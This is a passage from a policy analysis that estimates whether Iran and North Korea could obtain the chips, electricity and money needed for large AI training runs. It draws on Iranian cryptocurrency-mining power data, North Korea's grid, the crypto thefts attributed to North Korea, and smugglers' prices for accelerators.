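Cases brought by the United States give little reason to think that large shipments of accelerators have reached Iran. *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*, the U.S. Treasury's August 2026 announcement, describes a network of more than 20 people and companies buying for Iran's defence ministry and a military university. The goods it names include laser optics and an accelerometer, and several of the payments it describes were for tens of thousands of dollars, which would buy a handful of accelerators at most. Kurdistan24's *Washington Unmasks Iranian Network Allegedly Defrauding U.S. Tech Firms* (May 2026) reports an earlier case involving millions of dollars' worth of equipment, mostly specialised test and detection gear. Either Iran's military buyers weren't looking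 for accelerators or investigators missed the purchases.

### What North Korea is known to have

The evidence on North Korea comes mostly from its scientists' publications. The Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a South Korean state think tank with ties to the country's intelligence service, reviewed recent North Korean AI studies in a report dated 30 November 2025. It found researchers using an Nvidia gaming card that press accounts call the "GeForce RTX 2700". Nvidia never sold a card by that name, so the card was probably the RTX 2070, released in 2018.

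The studies came from the Mathematics Research Institute of the Academy of Sciences and from an institution named as Pyongyang Lee University in Particle.news' *South Korean Report*, a summary of the press coverage. They covered face recognition, tracking several objects at once, synthetic voices and identifying accents. Most of this work can run on a single card. The researchers were trying to improve accuracy and speed with limited computing power, as one would expect if they had little of it.

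INSS did not say how many cards North Korea has. An RTX 2070 performs about 15 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it takes nearly 70 to equal one H100 at peak, and more than 21,000 to match the 320 H100s needed for a 10^24 run. In practice the number would be higher, because each card has only eight gigabytes of memory and there is no fast way to connect thousands of them. These limits make the cards impractical for a large run.

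A follow-up INSS report in June 2026 similarly found that North Korea relies on older Nvidia cards and Qualcomm chips for military, surveillance and hacking uses of AI, according to Ground News' *North Korea uses older Nvidia, Qualcomm tech to boost AI capabilities*. INSS took this as a sign that the country can make some progress without advanced infrastructure. North Korea has not deployed any cutting-edge models, according to Parameter's account of the November report, *North Korea Uses NVIDIA GPUs to Advance AI Research*.

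The scientists who publish papers may not have the best equipment, which weakens these findings. 38 North's *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) describes how the government has made AI a priority since at least 2019, when it changed the constitution to promote the digital economy and set up an Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) argues that Pyongyang treats AI as a way to amplify its existing strengths. A weapons laboratory or hacking unit could have a few servers of modern accelerators without mentioning them in a journal, though no court case, leak or satellite image has shown that one does.

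### How wide the estimate has to be

No public source gives the date and number of chips for any shipment of data-centre accelerators, such as the H100, to either country. How strongly this suggests that there were no shipments depends on how often investigators detect them. If each shipment had a 25 per cent chance of being detected, which is Epoch AI's central guess for the trade with China, there would be about a 32 per cent chance that four shipments to Iran had all gone unnoticed, and about a 6 per cent chance that ten had.

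This calculation treats the shipments as independent, which they probably wouldn't be, since one arrest can expose a chain of earlier deals. But investigators are concentrating on China, so the detection rate for Iran may be lower. The war has also made Iran harder to observe. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) reports that internet blackouts have left large gaps in what outsiders know about the country's AI. The absence of known cases is therefore decent evidence against a steady flow of thousands of chips, but weak evidence against a few hundred.

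| Known holding | What is documented | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Simorgh, Iran, 2021 | 30 petaflops at 16-bit precision, as claimed by the operator | About 30 |
| IPM computing centre, Iran | Gaming cards up to the RTX 3090, number unknown | 1 per 28 RTX 3090s |
| National GPU farm, Iran, 2025 | Equipment procured, number and type unknown | Probably hundreds; about 2,000 if it took the whole AI budget |
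| Sharif University, Iran | Servers destroyed in April 2026, number unknown | Unknown |
| Research institutes, North Korea, 2025 | Gaming cards, probably RTX 2070, number unknown | 1 per 70 cards |

For Iran, a fair range for late 2026 is about 30 to 2,000 H100-equivalents, with a figure in the hundreds more likely than either end. For North Korea, the range is almost none to perhaps 1,000, and the low end is more likely. Reaching 1,000 would take one large undetected purchase. These estimates rest on thin evidence, and a single leaked invoice could change them.

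Both ranges include 320, the number of chips needed for a 10^24 run. Iran may already own that many, and either state could plausibly buy them in one or two deals. Neither is likely to have the 3,200 chips needed for a 10^25 run now, but Iran could probably collect them over a year or two if its leaders made it a priority. North Korea might also do so, but with more difficulty, since its borders are easier to watch and almost everything would have to come through China or Russia.

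A 10^26 FLOP run is much harder because it needs 32,000 chips, sixteen times the top of Iran's range. Nvidia, American investigators and journalists would probably notice a purchase that large well before it was complete. A 10^27 FLOP run would need nearly half as many chips as smugglers are thought to have brought into China in total through 2025, and neither state could get that many without a government willing to supply them.

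## Whether the electricity exists, and what Iran's cryptocurrency mining shows

The AI chips that Iran or North Korea may already own need very little electricity. The top of Iran's likely range, 2,000 H100-equivalents, would draw only about 5 megawatts. By the highest official estimate, Iran's bitcoin miners use 400 times as much. Much of that power could never supply a training run, so the mining does not show that Iran has enough electricity for a large AI programme and lacks only the chips.

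Bitcoin miners earn coins by supplying the computing power that validates transactions on a shared ledger (Congressional Research Service, *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector*, 2026). Their machines do this by guessing the answer to a puzzle trillions of times a second. Once a miner has bought the machines, electricity is nearly all the remaining cost, so miners look for places where power is cheap.

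### How Iran came to mine bitcoin

Few places have cheaper power than Iran. Mohammad Allahdad, the chief executive of the state grid company Tavanir, said in October 2026 that Iran exports electricity at about 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, while its farmers pay less than 0.2 cents (عسگری (2026), in *استخراج غیرمجاز رمزارز سالانه 2.5میلیارد دلار به کشور خسارت می‌زند*, a Persian news report). Sanctions also gave the government a reason to favor mining. Robinson (2021), in *How Iran Uses Bitcoin Mining to Evade Sanctions*, pointed out that Iran's oil exports had fallen by 70 per cent and that mining let the country earn hundreds of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency, which it could spend on imports.

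The government recognised mining as a legal industry in the summer of 2019. In 2020 it ordered miners to register and disclose their identities, the size of their farms and the machines they used. It also raised their tariff from 482 to 1,930 rials per kilowatt-hour, according to CoinDesk. That was a rise from about 1.1 to 4.6 cents at the official exchange rate, but the rial was worth much less on the open market, so the real price in dollars was lower. Gladwin, of the cryptocurrency news site Decrypt, explains that licensed miners were also supposed to hand their coins to the central bank, which gave many miners a reason to stay hidden.

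Most miners never took a licence. In May 2021 Fortune (2021) put the unlicensed share at 85 per cent, and Allahdad now says more than 95 per cent of mining machines run on unauthorised power. Some owners connect to the grid illegally, and others use electricity meant for farms or factories. On 2 December 2026 parliament approved an article that would make unlicensed miners pay two to four times the value of the energy they used and forfeit their machines, with possible prison terms for repeat offenders (ПРАЙМ's *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (2026)).

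Nobody outside Iran knows how much of the mining belongs to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force with a large business empire. The Iranian journalist Ehsan Norouzi wrote in 2019 that the Guards control a wide network of religious schools, mosques and other bodies that receive free electricity, but he told CoinDesk there was no proof that all of them were mining. The US Treasury and Israel have targeted bitcoin wallets that they link to the Guards' funding of allied armed groups, and Naharnet (2024) took this as a sign that the Guards may also mine. This is weak evidence, since the Guards could have bought the coins or accepted them as payment. Middle East Forum's *How Iran’s Cryptocurrency Gamble Empowers the Revolutionary Guards and Drains the State*, an opinion essay, argues that mining has strengthened the Guards and worsened the energy crisis.

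Foreign companies, mostly from China, also came to Iran to mine cryptocurrency, which may be a precedent for foreign AI developers. The best-known farm was in a special economic zone at Rafsanjan, in the south-eastern province of Kerman. An Iranian-Chinese investment group operated it, and Iranian miners told CoinDesk that the Chinese investor was a company called RHY.

Accounts of the farm's size differ. RHY advertised a 175-megawatt mine in a video that appears to show Iran, and IranWire reports that Iranian media and the state electricity company also gave 175 megawatts, out of 600 allotted to all mining farms. But the farm's electricity bill showed a little under 60 megawatts over one month. Iran International cites a claim of 10,000 machines, which would draw at most about 35 megawatts, because the highest-power models of the time used about 3.5 kilowatts each. The bill is the best evidence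 of the three, since the farm had to pay it.

In January 2021 the authorities shut down the Rafsanjan farm, blaming it for straining the grid during a wave of blackouts. In April the local member of parliament announced that it would reopen, because the Chinese money "should not be lost". A month later the government banned all mining until the autumn.

### How much power the miners use

Elliptic, the blockchain analysis company that Robinson co-founded, estimated in May 2021 that 4.5 per cent of all bitcoin mining took place in Iran. According to The Independent, it combined data that the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance had collected from miners up to April 2020 with an official Iranian statement that miners used up to 600 megawatts. Gladwin gives Iran's share as 7.5 per cent in March 2021 and 0.12 per cent a year later. Mining probably did fall after the ban, but hardly by that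 much. Researchers locate miners mainly through their internet addresses, which illegal miners can disguise and have good reason to.

Tavanir's own estimates are much higher than in 2021. In March 2025 one of its deputy managers said that about 700,000 illegal machines were still using around 2,000 megawatts, and that the company had already seized 240,000 others, according to Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown*. In October 2026 Allahdad again estimated the load at more than 2,000 megawatts and said some machines run on gas-fuelled generators rather than the grid.

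The research centre of Iran's parliament estimated about half that in September 2026, at 930 to 1,200 megawatts. It used two methods, which عسگری (2026) describes in *۱۴ درصد ناترازی تابستان زیر سر ماینرها بود*. One starts from the hashrate, the number of guesses that all the machines in Iran make per second, which was 10 exahashes (10 × 10^18) at the end of 2025. The centre assumed that each machine makes 13 to 15 trillion guesses a second and draws 1,300 to 1,500 watts, which implies around 700,000 machines and at most 1,040 to 1,150 megawatts.

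The other method uses the nationwide internet shutdown of January 2026. Miners can't earn offline, so the researchers compared electricity use before the shutdown and a week into it, between 3 and 5 a.m., when little else changes. Average demand had dropped by 930 megawatts. Some of that drop may have come from other businesses losing their connections, which would make the figure too high. But the figure leaves out miners with private generators.

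Tavanir and the parliamentary researchers therefore agree that there are about 700,000 machines but disagree about how much power each one uses. Tavanir's figures work out to about 2.9 kilowatts per machine, typical of a fairly modern model. But 700,000 modern machines would produce several times the hashrate recorded for Iran. Either most of Iran's mining is missing from the hashrate data, or Tavanir has overstated the power use. Tavanir has a motive to overstate it, because illegal miners are a convenient explanation for blackouts. Ziya Sadr, an Iranian bitcoin advocate, complained in 2021: "They shut down miners, but we still have blackouts." About 1,000 megawatts is the better estimate for the period before the war.

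The current load is harder to judge. After the war, Iran's measured hashrate fell to about 2 exahashes, a fifth of its earlier level. On the research centre's assumptions about each machine, that would draw about 200 megawatts, a tenth of what Allahdad reported that autumn. Miners may have hidden their locations better, or the internet restrictions may have cut many off. A range of 200 to 1,000 megawatts is probably fairer than either figure alone.

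### What carries over from mining to training

Mining machines can't train models, so a farm's owner would have to replace every one of them. The owner would still have the building, the transformers, the power line and the experience of getting them.

A mining farm can also run in conditions that would ruin a training run. Its machines guess independently and don't need to exchange data, so a slow internet connection is enough for the whole farm. If the power fails for two hours, the owner loses only two hours of income. A training run needs its accelerators in one place, with fast links between them.

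This is why most of the national mining load can't count towards a training run. Since 2020 the authorities have found more than 300,000 illegal machines at about 17,000 sites, according to figures a member of parliament gave alongside Allahdad. The average site had about 18 machines, which together would draw around 50 kilowatts, enough for some 20 H100-equivalents.

Cooling is also harder for AI than for mining. A fan-cooled mining machine gives off between 1 and 3.5 kilowatts of heat, and a mining farm can be little more than a shed with good airflow. A server with eight H100s gives off about 10 kilowatts in a box not much bigger, and the newest racks give off more than 100 kilowatts and need liquid cooling. An operator could spread older accelerators out and cool them with air, but this would require longer cables and a larger building.

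Cryptocurrency mining shows that people in Iran can import electronics by the hundred thousand, despite sanctions and at times without any legal way to do so. One Chinese miner told a Chinese news site in 2019 that he had moved 3,000 machines to Iran. A co-founder of Lubian, a Chinese mining company, said that it had its own customs clearance channels and good relations with Iranian ministries and even the army. But Chinese factories sell mining machines to anyone, and a used one may cost a few hundred dollars. An Nvidia H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars, and Nvidia and several governments try to keep it out of Iran.

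The Rafsanjan farm's electricity bill also shows that Iran can deliver about 60 megawatts to one new site. The farm sat next to high-voltage lines, according to the Blockchain Association of Iran. A Ukrainian company told CoinDesk that it had obtained a licence for its own farm in two and a half months, which is quick for a new industrial load in any country.

The Iranian state also favours some electricity users, such as the mosques that get it free. But a licence and Chinese investors did not protect the bitcoin farm in Rafsanjan when the blackouts came. A project owned by the Revolutionary Guards or the defence ministry would presumably rank higher than a foreign bitcoin farm, but it would still compete for power with hospitals and air conditioners.

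### From megawatts to accelerators

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but processors, memory, network equipment and cooling need power as well. The Horinger site uses about 2.1 kilowatts in total per H100-equivalent, and a site in Iran's hotter climate would need more cooling. Adding about 20 per cent for this gives 2.5 kilowatts, so 2,000 megawatts could power 800,000 H100-equivalents.

Rationing reduces this further. Suppose the site loses power for two days out of every seven, as a factory might during a bad summer. The table gives the compute the chips could then deliver in 90 days, at the 40 per cent utilisation assumed throughout.

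| Load | Megawatts | H100-equivalents it could feed | Equivalent running without a break | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mining, Tavanir, 2026 | 2,000 | 800,000 | 570,000 | 1.8 × 10^27 |
| All mining, parliament's researchers, low figure | 930 | 370,000 | 270,000 | 8 × 10^26 |
| All mining, from the post-war hashrate | 200 | 80,000 | 57,000 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| Rafsanjan farm, as advertised | 175 | 70,000 | 50,000 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
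| Rafsanjan farm, as billed | 60 | 24,000 | 17,000 | 5 × 10^25 |

Only the Rafsanjan rows describe power delivered to a single site, so they are the relevant ones for a single training run. The billed figure would support a run of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU's threshold and half of California's. Uninterrupted power would raise that to about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Iran has therefore already connected one commercial site that could come close to powering a 10^26 FLOP run.

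Short power cuts would lengthen a training run but not end it. Developers save a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals and restart from the last copy after a failure. If the site lost power for two hours every day, and each cut also erased half an hour of unsaved work and required an hour to restart, the site would lose three and a half hours a day. A 90-day run would then take about 105 days. Batteries could instead keep the site running through the cuts. A 60-megawatt site would need 120 megawatt-hours of storage to cover two hours, which would cost about $24 million at an assumed $200 per kilowatt-hour, compared with nearly $2 billion for the site's accelerators at Horinger prices.

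Cheap power alone does not give Iran AI capacity. By Tavanir's count, Iranian cryptocurrency miners use nearly twice as much electricity as New Carlisle, but Iran probably has only a few hundred H100-equivalents, which need about one megawatt. Its electricity could power hundreds of times more accelerators than it owns, so another power station would not increase its training capacity.

Iran's low electricity price also matters little for AI training. The type of bitcoin machine the parliamentary researchers assumed uses about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs $100 at Iran's export price and about $2 at the farm tariff. That difference can decide whether a miner makes money. But a training run's electricity bill is a small fraction of its hardware cost even at the export price, and a sanctioned buyer would pay far more in markups on smuggled chips than it could save on power.

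### Iran's shortages and the gas alternative

Iran's power stations have a total capacity of around 100,000 megawatts. In July 2025, Iran International quoted Tavanir's then chief executive as putting record demand above 70,000 megawatts. The country still runs short every summer because much of that capacity isn't available when people need it. Heat lowers the output of gas turbines, drought cuts hydropower, and some plants are old or lack fuel.

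The parliamentary researchers calculated that, in the summer they modelled, the grid could meet all demand in only 5.2 per cent of hours and was short by more than 10,000 megawatts in 17.9 per cent. Without illegal mining, the hours with no shortage would rise to 33.6 per cent. A new AI site of several hundred megawatts would worsen the shortages, and ordinary Iranians would notice. A 10^27 run needs at least 670 megawatts, about 1 per cent of record demand. A 10^25 run would need about 8 megawatts, too little to notice.

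The war made supply worse. Anadolu Ajansı reported in June 2026 that more than 7,000 megawatts of power plants had suffered heavy damage between 28 February and 8 April, and that Iran had repaired over 2,500 of them. In August the energy minister, Abbas Aliabadi, put the loss at 4,200 megawatts and said that the state-owned plants were working again and the private ones were due back by the following summer (Vesti.az's *Война лишила Иран 4200 МВт электрогенерирующих мощностей* (2026)). The figures may be consistent if the minister counted only what was still out of service. American strikes in July also hit energy sites in the south, and the energy ministry asked people there to switch off their air conditioners at peak hours (Naharnet's *Iran urges citizens to cut electricity use after US strikes* (2026)).

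Allahdad reports that the shortfall in the summer of 2026 was about 10,000 megawatts smaller than the year before, a drop of 42 per cent. If both numbers measure the same thing, a shortage of about 14,000 megawatts remained. Part of the drop may have come from damaged factories needing less power, in which case the shortage could grow again as they reopen. Restrictions on households fell by 76 per cent but those on industry by only 36 per cent, so the government still protects homes at the expense of factories when power is scarce. An AI site without special status would face cuts along with the factories.

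Iran runs short of electricity in both winter and summer. In winter, homes burn so much gas for heating that power stations can run out of fuel. Vice-President Mohammad Jafar Ghaempanah recently warned that a gas shortage could force limits on power plants, businesses and households, according to ПРАЙМ. A 90-day training run would fit best between March and early June, after the heating season and before the worst of the summer heat. An operator who missed that window could pause the run or accept interruptions.

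An operator could also avoid the grid by burning gas on site, as some miners already do. If a site for a 10^26 run needed 80 megawatts and its generators turned 40 per cent of the gas's energy into electricity, it would burn about half a million cubic metres of gas a day. That is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the roughly 700 million Iran produced each day before the war. Iran's oil fields also burn off tens of millions of cubic metres a day as waste. The site would need only about 1 per cent of that, although waste gas needs cleaning before a generator can use it. The Iranian engineering group MAPNA builds gas turbines, so the operator would not have to import them.

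Thousands of accelerators working in step raise and lower their power use together, sometimes within a second. A national grid absorbs swings of that size, but a private plant with a few isolated generators may not. xAI installed large batteries at its first Colossus site, where it also ran gas turbines, partly to smooth such swings. Iran could buy similar batteries from China more easily than it could buy accelerators, so on-site gas looks workable at 80 megawatts. At 800 megawatts, Iran would have to build a full-sized power station for one customer and keep it supplied with gas through the winter.

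### North Korea's much smaller margin

North Korea has no fuel surplus or cryptocurrency mining industry comparable to Iran's. South Korea's statistics agency estimates that the North generated 25.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, 4.2 per cent of the South's output (The Korea Times' *N. Korea drums up renewable energy use amid sanctions-caused electricity shortage* (2026)). That is an average of about 2.9 gigawatts, less than three times what New Carlisle can draw.

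Even that estimate may be too high. The South Korean agency estimated that North Korea's thermal power stations generated 11.2 billion kilowatt-hours in 2020, while the Nautilus Institute, an American research group, estimated 3.3 billion. 38 North's *North Korea's Energy Sector* (2023) could not explain the difference because neither group has published enough about its methods. It notes, however, that a North Korean official's claim of 70 per cent renewable energy fits the lower number better. If the South Korean figure for 2024 were too high by the same amount, average generation would be about 2 gigawatts.

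The shares below use 45 and 450 megawatts for the two largest runs, assuming efficient American hardware, and the Horinger rate for the two smallest.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Site | Share of a 2.9 GW average | Share of a 2 GW average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.7 MW | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| 10^25 | 7 MW | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 10^26 | 45 MW | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 10^27 | 450 MW | 16% | 23% |

With Chinese chips at the Horinger rate, the two largest sites would need 67 and 670 megawatts, and the larger would take 23 to 34 per cent of North Korea's electricity. No government could hide that from its own population, and North Korea could hardly spare the power. But the 45-megawatt site would use only about as much as a large factory, and the government already decides which factories get power.

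38 North's *Beyond Pyongyang* (2026) describes a two-tier grid that serves military and industrial users first, though people who have left the country say that even factories and official buildings often go without power. Ishimaru and Kang (2026), of the news agency ASIAPRESS, report that homes in provincial capitals got about three hours of electricity a day, and that in September 2025 the government ordered suppliers to concentrate power on the railways. Pyongyang has a better supply, and recent visitors have not noticed blackouts there. Satellites recorded an increase in light at night across the country between 2023 and 2026. A 45-megawatt site would most plausibly be near the capital or beside a hydropower station that it didn't have to share.

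The supply is also seasonal and slow to grow. About 60 per cent of generating capacity is hydropower, which produces less in the dry, frozen winter, and North Korea has built no new coal stations in the past decade. An experimental reactor at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site, appears to be starting up. Outside analysts usually expect it to produce 25 to 30 megawatts of electricity, so even its full output would be less than a 10^26 training run needs.

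At the lowest threshold, though, even North Korea's poor grid isn't an obstacle. A new solar plant at Haeju, a provincial capital, is said to produce 10 megawatts in full sun. It might average 1.5 megawatts over a whole day, twice the 0.7 megawatts a 10^24 run needs, but the operator would need batteries for the night. Diesel generators would also work, burning about 380,000 litres, or 2,400 barrels, over a 90-day run. That is about 0.5 per cent of the 500,000 barrels of refined oil the UN allows to be shipped to North Korea each year.

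## Whether stolen cryptocurrency or state revenue could pay for it

A site for a 10^24 FLOP run would cost about $25 million with Chinese chips, and North Korea's hackers steal many times that amount every year. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.4 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest exchange. It was the biggest theft of its kind, and the FBI blamed North Korea. At the Horinger rate, the whole sum would buy a cluster that could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, half the compute of Grok 4. But nearly half the money is already out of the thieves' reach, and the rest is losing value.

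### How much North Korea has stolen

Even before Binance, 2025 was a record year for North Korean cryptocurrency theft. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* attributes 79 of that year's 656 cryptocurrency security incidents to North Korea, accounting for $2.06 billion of the $3.4 billion stolen worldwide. Nearly three quarters of North Korea's share came from the February 2025 theft of about $1.5 billion from the Dubai exchange Bybit, though Fortune (2025) puts that loss at $1.4 billion.

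The Binance theft was over four times larger. Most of the money left in about 20 minutes, according to *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, a tally by the American cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs. Two other tracing companies, Elliptic and Chainalysis, also blamed North Korea within a day, and the FBI did so on 31 October, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. North Korea denies it. The companies rely largely on resemblances to earlier thefts, and Elliptic cautions that a blockchain records wallets, not the people who control them. Still, all three companies and the FBI agree, and few other groups have ever stolen on this scale.

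TRM Labs counts $12.8 billion stolen by North Korea across 100 incidents since 2017, including $7.4 billion in 2026. North Korea had therefore taken about $5.4 billion by the end of 2025, less than it later took from Binance in one evening. Five thefts make up $9.1 billion of the total. A government could not plan a multi-year building programme with much confidence around income this uneven.

Other counts are higher. Chainalysis put the total at $6.75 billion or more by the end of 2025, according to White (2026), in *It’s always North Korea*, and Elliptic had it above $6 billion by that October, according to DL News' *How North Korean hackers stole a record $2bn in crypto* (2025). There are several reasons for the gap:

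- Each company decides for itself which thefts to attribute to North Korea.
- Hundreds of small thefts from individuals and minor projects never enter the main tallies, as the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* points out.
- Cryptocurrency prices move. EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026) gives TRM's value for the Binance haul as $6.36 billion when the coins moved and $6.23 billion when TRM reported it a day later.
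- Some attributions come late. On 12 November the FBI blamed North Korea for a separate scheme that had stolen $400 million over 18 months, according to Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). TRM's total dates from 30 October and may not include it.

White treats all such totals as minimums, which seems right. But the Chainalysis and TRM totals differ by only about 25 per cent, and that matters less here than the gap between what North Korea has stolen and what it can spend.

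These sums are huge for a country as poor as North Korea. Lee (2026), in *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*, puts the Binance haul at 22 per cent of the country's gross domestic product in 2025. Reuters, in AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026), puts it at about a sixth. These shares imply an economy of about $29 billion and $38 billion respectively, and North Korea publishes too few statistics to rule out either figure.

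### How much of it North Korea can spend

Part of the Binance haul was in stablecoins, tokens that a company issues and keeps worth one dollar each. The issuer can block any wallet that holds them. Tether, the largest issuer, blocked $971 million within 37 minutes of the main theft, and Circle blocked another $823 million three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Other issuers and networks added to this over the following weeks. By 23 November the total frozen, seized or returned had passed $2.9 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). That is about 46 per cent of the haul.

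After the Bybit theft, the frozen share was only about 3 per cent. The hackers took ether, according to *North Korean hackers pull off the biggest heist of all time* (Morris, 2025). Ether, like bitcoin, has no issuer who can block it. So the share that North Korea keeps depends heavily on which coins it happens to steal, and the 46 per cent frozen this time is weak evidence of how much would be frozen after the next theft.

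Almost none of the frozen money has gone back to its owner. Binance received its first repayment, about $27.8 million, on 2 December, according to The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026). White expects Tether and Circle to return nearly all the stablecoins they blocked, but thinks that some of the other frozen funds, about $600 million in all, may stay where neither side can reach them. How much Binance recovers makes no difference to what North Korea can buy.

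TRM Labs valued the coins that the hackers still held, and that no issuer can freeze, at about $2.4 billion, made up of more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin. Subtracting the frozen money from the haul gives about $3.5 billion, and Reuters describes everything unfrozen as still in circulation. The published figures don't fully explain the difference of about $1 billion. Some of it was in other tokens, including 233 million XRP worth a little over $200 million, and the hackers probably lost some of it by swapping tokens in a hurry. The lower figure is safer to use because TRM ties it to specific coins.

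The haul has also shrunk in value. CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026) reports that about 488,000 ether linked to the theft had moved by 20 November, more than TRM counted at first, because the hackers had been turning other tokens into ether. At CoinLab's listed prices of about $58,400 for bitcoin and about $1,600 for ether, 18,270 bitcoin and 488,000 ether come to about $1.85 billion, nearly a quarter less than the holding was worth in October, even though the thieves now have more ether. The Bybit haul also lost value within days.

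The thieves also have to convert the stolen cryptocurrency into dollars. Elliptic found that they had cashed out little by 20 November. A week later, researchers had traced over $600 million of the haul through one exchange service, possibly counting some of it twice, but it was still cryptocurrency when it came out. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told Reuters that the process could take months or even years. A commentary on the Israeli news site Zman Israel, published five days after the theft, predicted heavy losses during conversion. Nobody has published a reliable figure for those losses, so the estimate below assumes 30 per cent.

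### From stolen money to chips

A buyer in North Korea would pay smugglers' prices. Dealers in the Chinese cases described earlier charged 1.3 to 2 times what the hardware had cost. An H100-equivalent normally costs $40,000, including its share of the servers, network and building, so at double that price it would cost $80,000. The cost at Horinger is almost exactly the same, so the $80,000 figure also applies to a buyer who gets Huawei chips with no markup.

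At that price the unfreezable coins, at their October value, would buy

$2.4 billion ÷ $80,000 = 30,000 H100-equivalents.

At 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That is roughly a tenth of a 10^27 FLOP run, the approximate frontier in late 2026, and roughly a hundred times the 10^24 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

The table repeats the calculation for other sums.

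| Sum used | Amount | H100-equivalents at $80,000 | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stolen since 2017 (TRM Labs) | $12.8 billion | 160,000 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Whole Binance haul | $6.36 billion | 80,000 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Haul minus frozen funds | $3.5 billion | 43,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Unfreezable coins, October value | $2.4 billion | 30,000 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Bitcoin and ether at CoinLab's prices | $1.85 billion | 23,000 | 7 × 10^25 |
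| The same, after losing 30 per cent in conversion | $1.3 billion | 16,000 | 5 × 10^25 |
| A tenth of that | $130 million | 1,600 | 5 × 10^24 |

North Korea could buy 16,000 H100-equivalents with its stolen cryptocurrency, after accounting for frozen funds, current coin prices, conversion losses and smugglers' markups. A cluster that size would reach half of California's threshold in 90 days. Dividing the headline figure of $6.36 billion by the normal price of $40,000 gives 159,000 H100-equivalents, enough to match Grok 4, but this is about ten times too high. TRM's total since 2017 would overstate what North Korea could buy even more, because the country has had years to spend the older money and presumably has.

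Even 16,000 is a generous estimate, because it leaves out the smaller runs that developers need before a large one and assumes that the state buys nothing else. The money would also arrive in instalments. If cashing out took two years, assembling the cluster would take at least that long, which is too slow to keep up with the frontier. A patient government could still cross a fixed threshold.

These corrections hardly matter at the lowest threshold. Even a tenth of the spendable money, shown in the last row, would buy five times the 320 chips needed for a 10^24 run. The $27.8 million that Binance got back on 2 December would by itself have bought about 350 chips, enough for such a run.

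### What else the money is for

North Korea's leaders have other uses for foreign currency. American officials claimed in 2023 that cybercrime paid for about half of the country's ballistic missile programme, according to White. The Straits Times' *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world’s best, experts say* (2026) also describes stolen cryptocurrency as a source of money for weapons and other military aims. The missile claim is hard to check because nobody outside the country knows what the programme costs. American officials also have an interest in linking theft to missiles, since doing so helps them persuade exchanges and other governments to act.

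The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, the group of eleven governments that took over from the UN panel, reported in 2025 that North Korea had used stablecoins in deals involving military equipment and raw materials such as copper, which is used in ammunition. White cites this as a sign that the state may not need to cash out at all. A dealer with a few hundred accelerators might also take payment in stablecoins, but the issuer could block them afterwards, and many sellers would avoid coins from a theft as famous as Binance's. The monitoring team's finding does not mention AI hardware, and copper and military equipment are what a state on a war footing would be expected to buy.

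The money also has to cover fuel, food, machinery and the luxury goods that keep the elite loyal, and outsiders don't know how Kim Jong Un divides it. A cluster for a 10^26 run would cost about $2.6 billion at smugglers' prices, which is 7 to 9 per cent of a year's GDP on Reuters' and Lee's figures. Buying it would mean taking money from something the army wants. A cluster for a 10^25 run would cost about $260 million, under 1 per cent of GDP, which is the kind of sum a dictator can set aside for a favoured project.

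The hackers kept about 97 per cent of the Bybit haul out of reach of any freeze, and they had 21 months to convert it by late 2026. At $80,000 per chip, even half of that money would have bought about 9,000 H100-equivalents. Yet the South Korean think tank INSS still found North Korean researchers using old gaming cards in November 2025 and older Nvidia hardware in June 2026. The leadership may have chosen to spend the money elsewhere, failed to get the chips, or built a secret cluster that nobody has found. Only a secret cluster would mean that stolen money had already paid for serious AI capacity, and INSS can't rule one out because it relied mainly on open sources.

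### Wages from abroad

North Korea also earns money by placing IT workers in foreign companies under false identities. The UN Panel of Experts estimated in 2024 that these workers brought in $250 million to $600 million a year. The state takes all but a small part of their pay.

This income is smaller than the proceeds of theft in a good year, but it is steadier, and it comes as wages rather than as cryptocurrency that investigators are watching. In principle, a year of it would almost pay for one 10^25 cluster at the low end and would pay for two at the high end.

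American authorities have seized little of the money from North Korea's IT worker scheme. The Justice Department confiscated $7.74 million in one case, SC Media reports, which is between 1 and 3 per cent of the scheme's estimated annual earnings. Prosecutors linked that money to a representative of North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank, the state bank that handles foreign currency, so the wages seem to be pooled with other foreign earnings. The department's *Justice Department Announces Nationwide Actions to Combat Illicit North Korean Government Revenue* says that North Korea uses both the IT work and the thefts to pay for weapons "and other priorities", but does not say what share goes to each.

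North Korea also earns income from arms sales to Russia. Outside estimates of their value run into billions of dollars but vary widely, and Russia appears to pay largely in oil, food and military technology. North Korea can't use these to buy accelerators from a dealer, but they free up money it would otherwise spend on fuel and food.

### Iran's oil income and its AI budget

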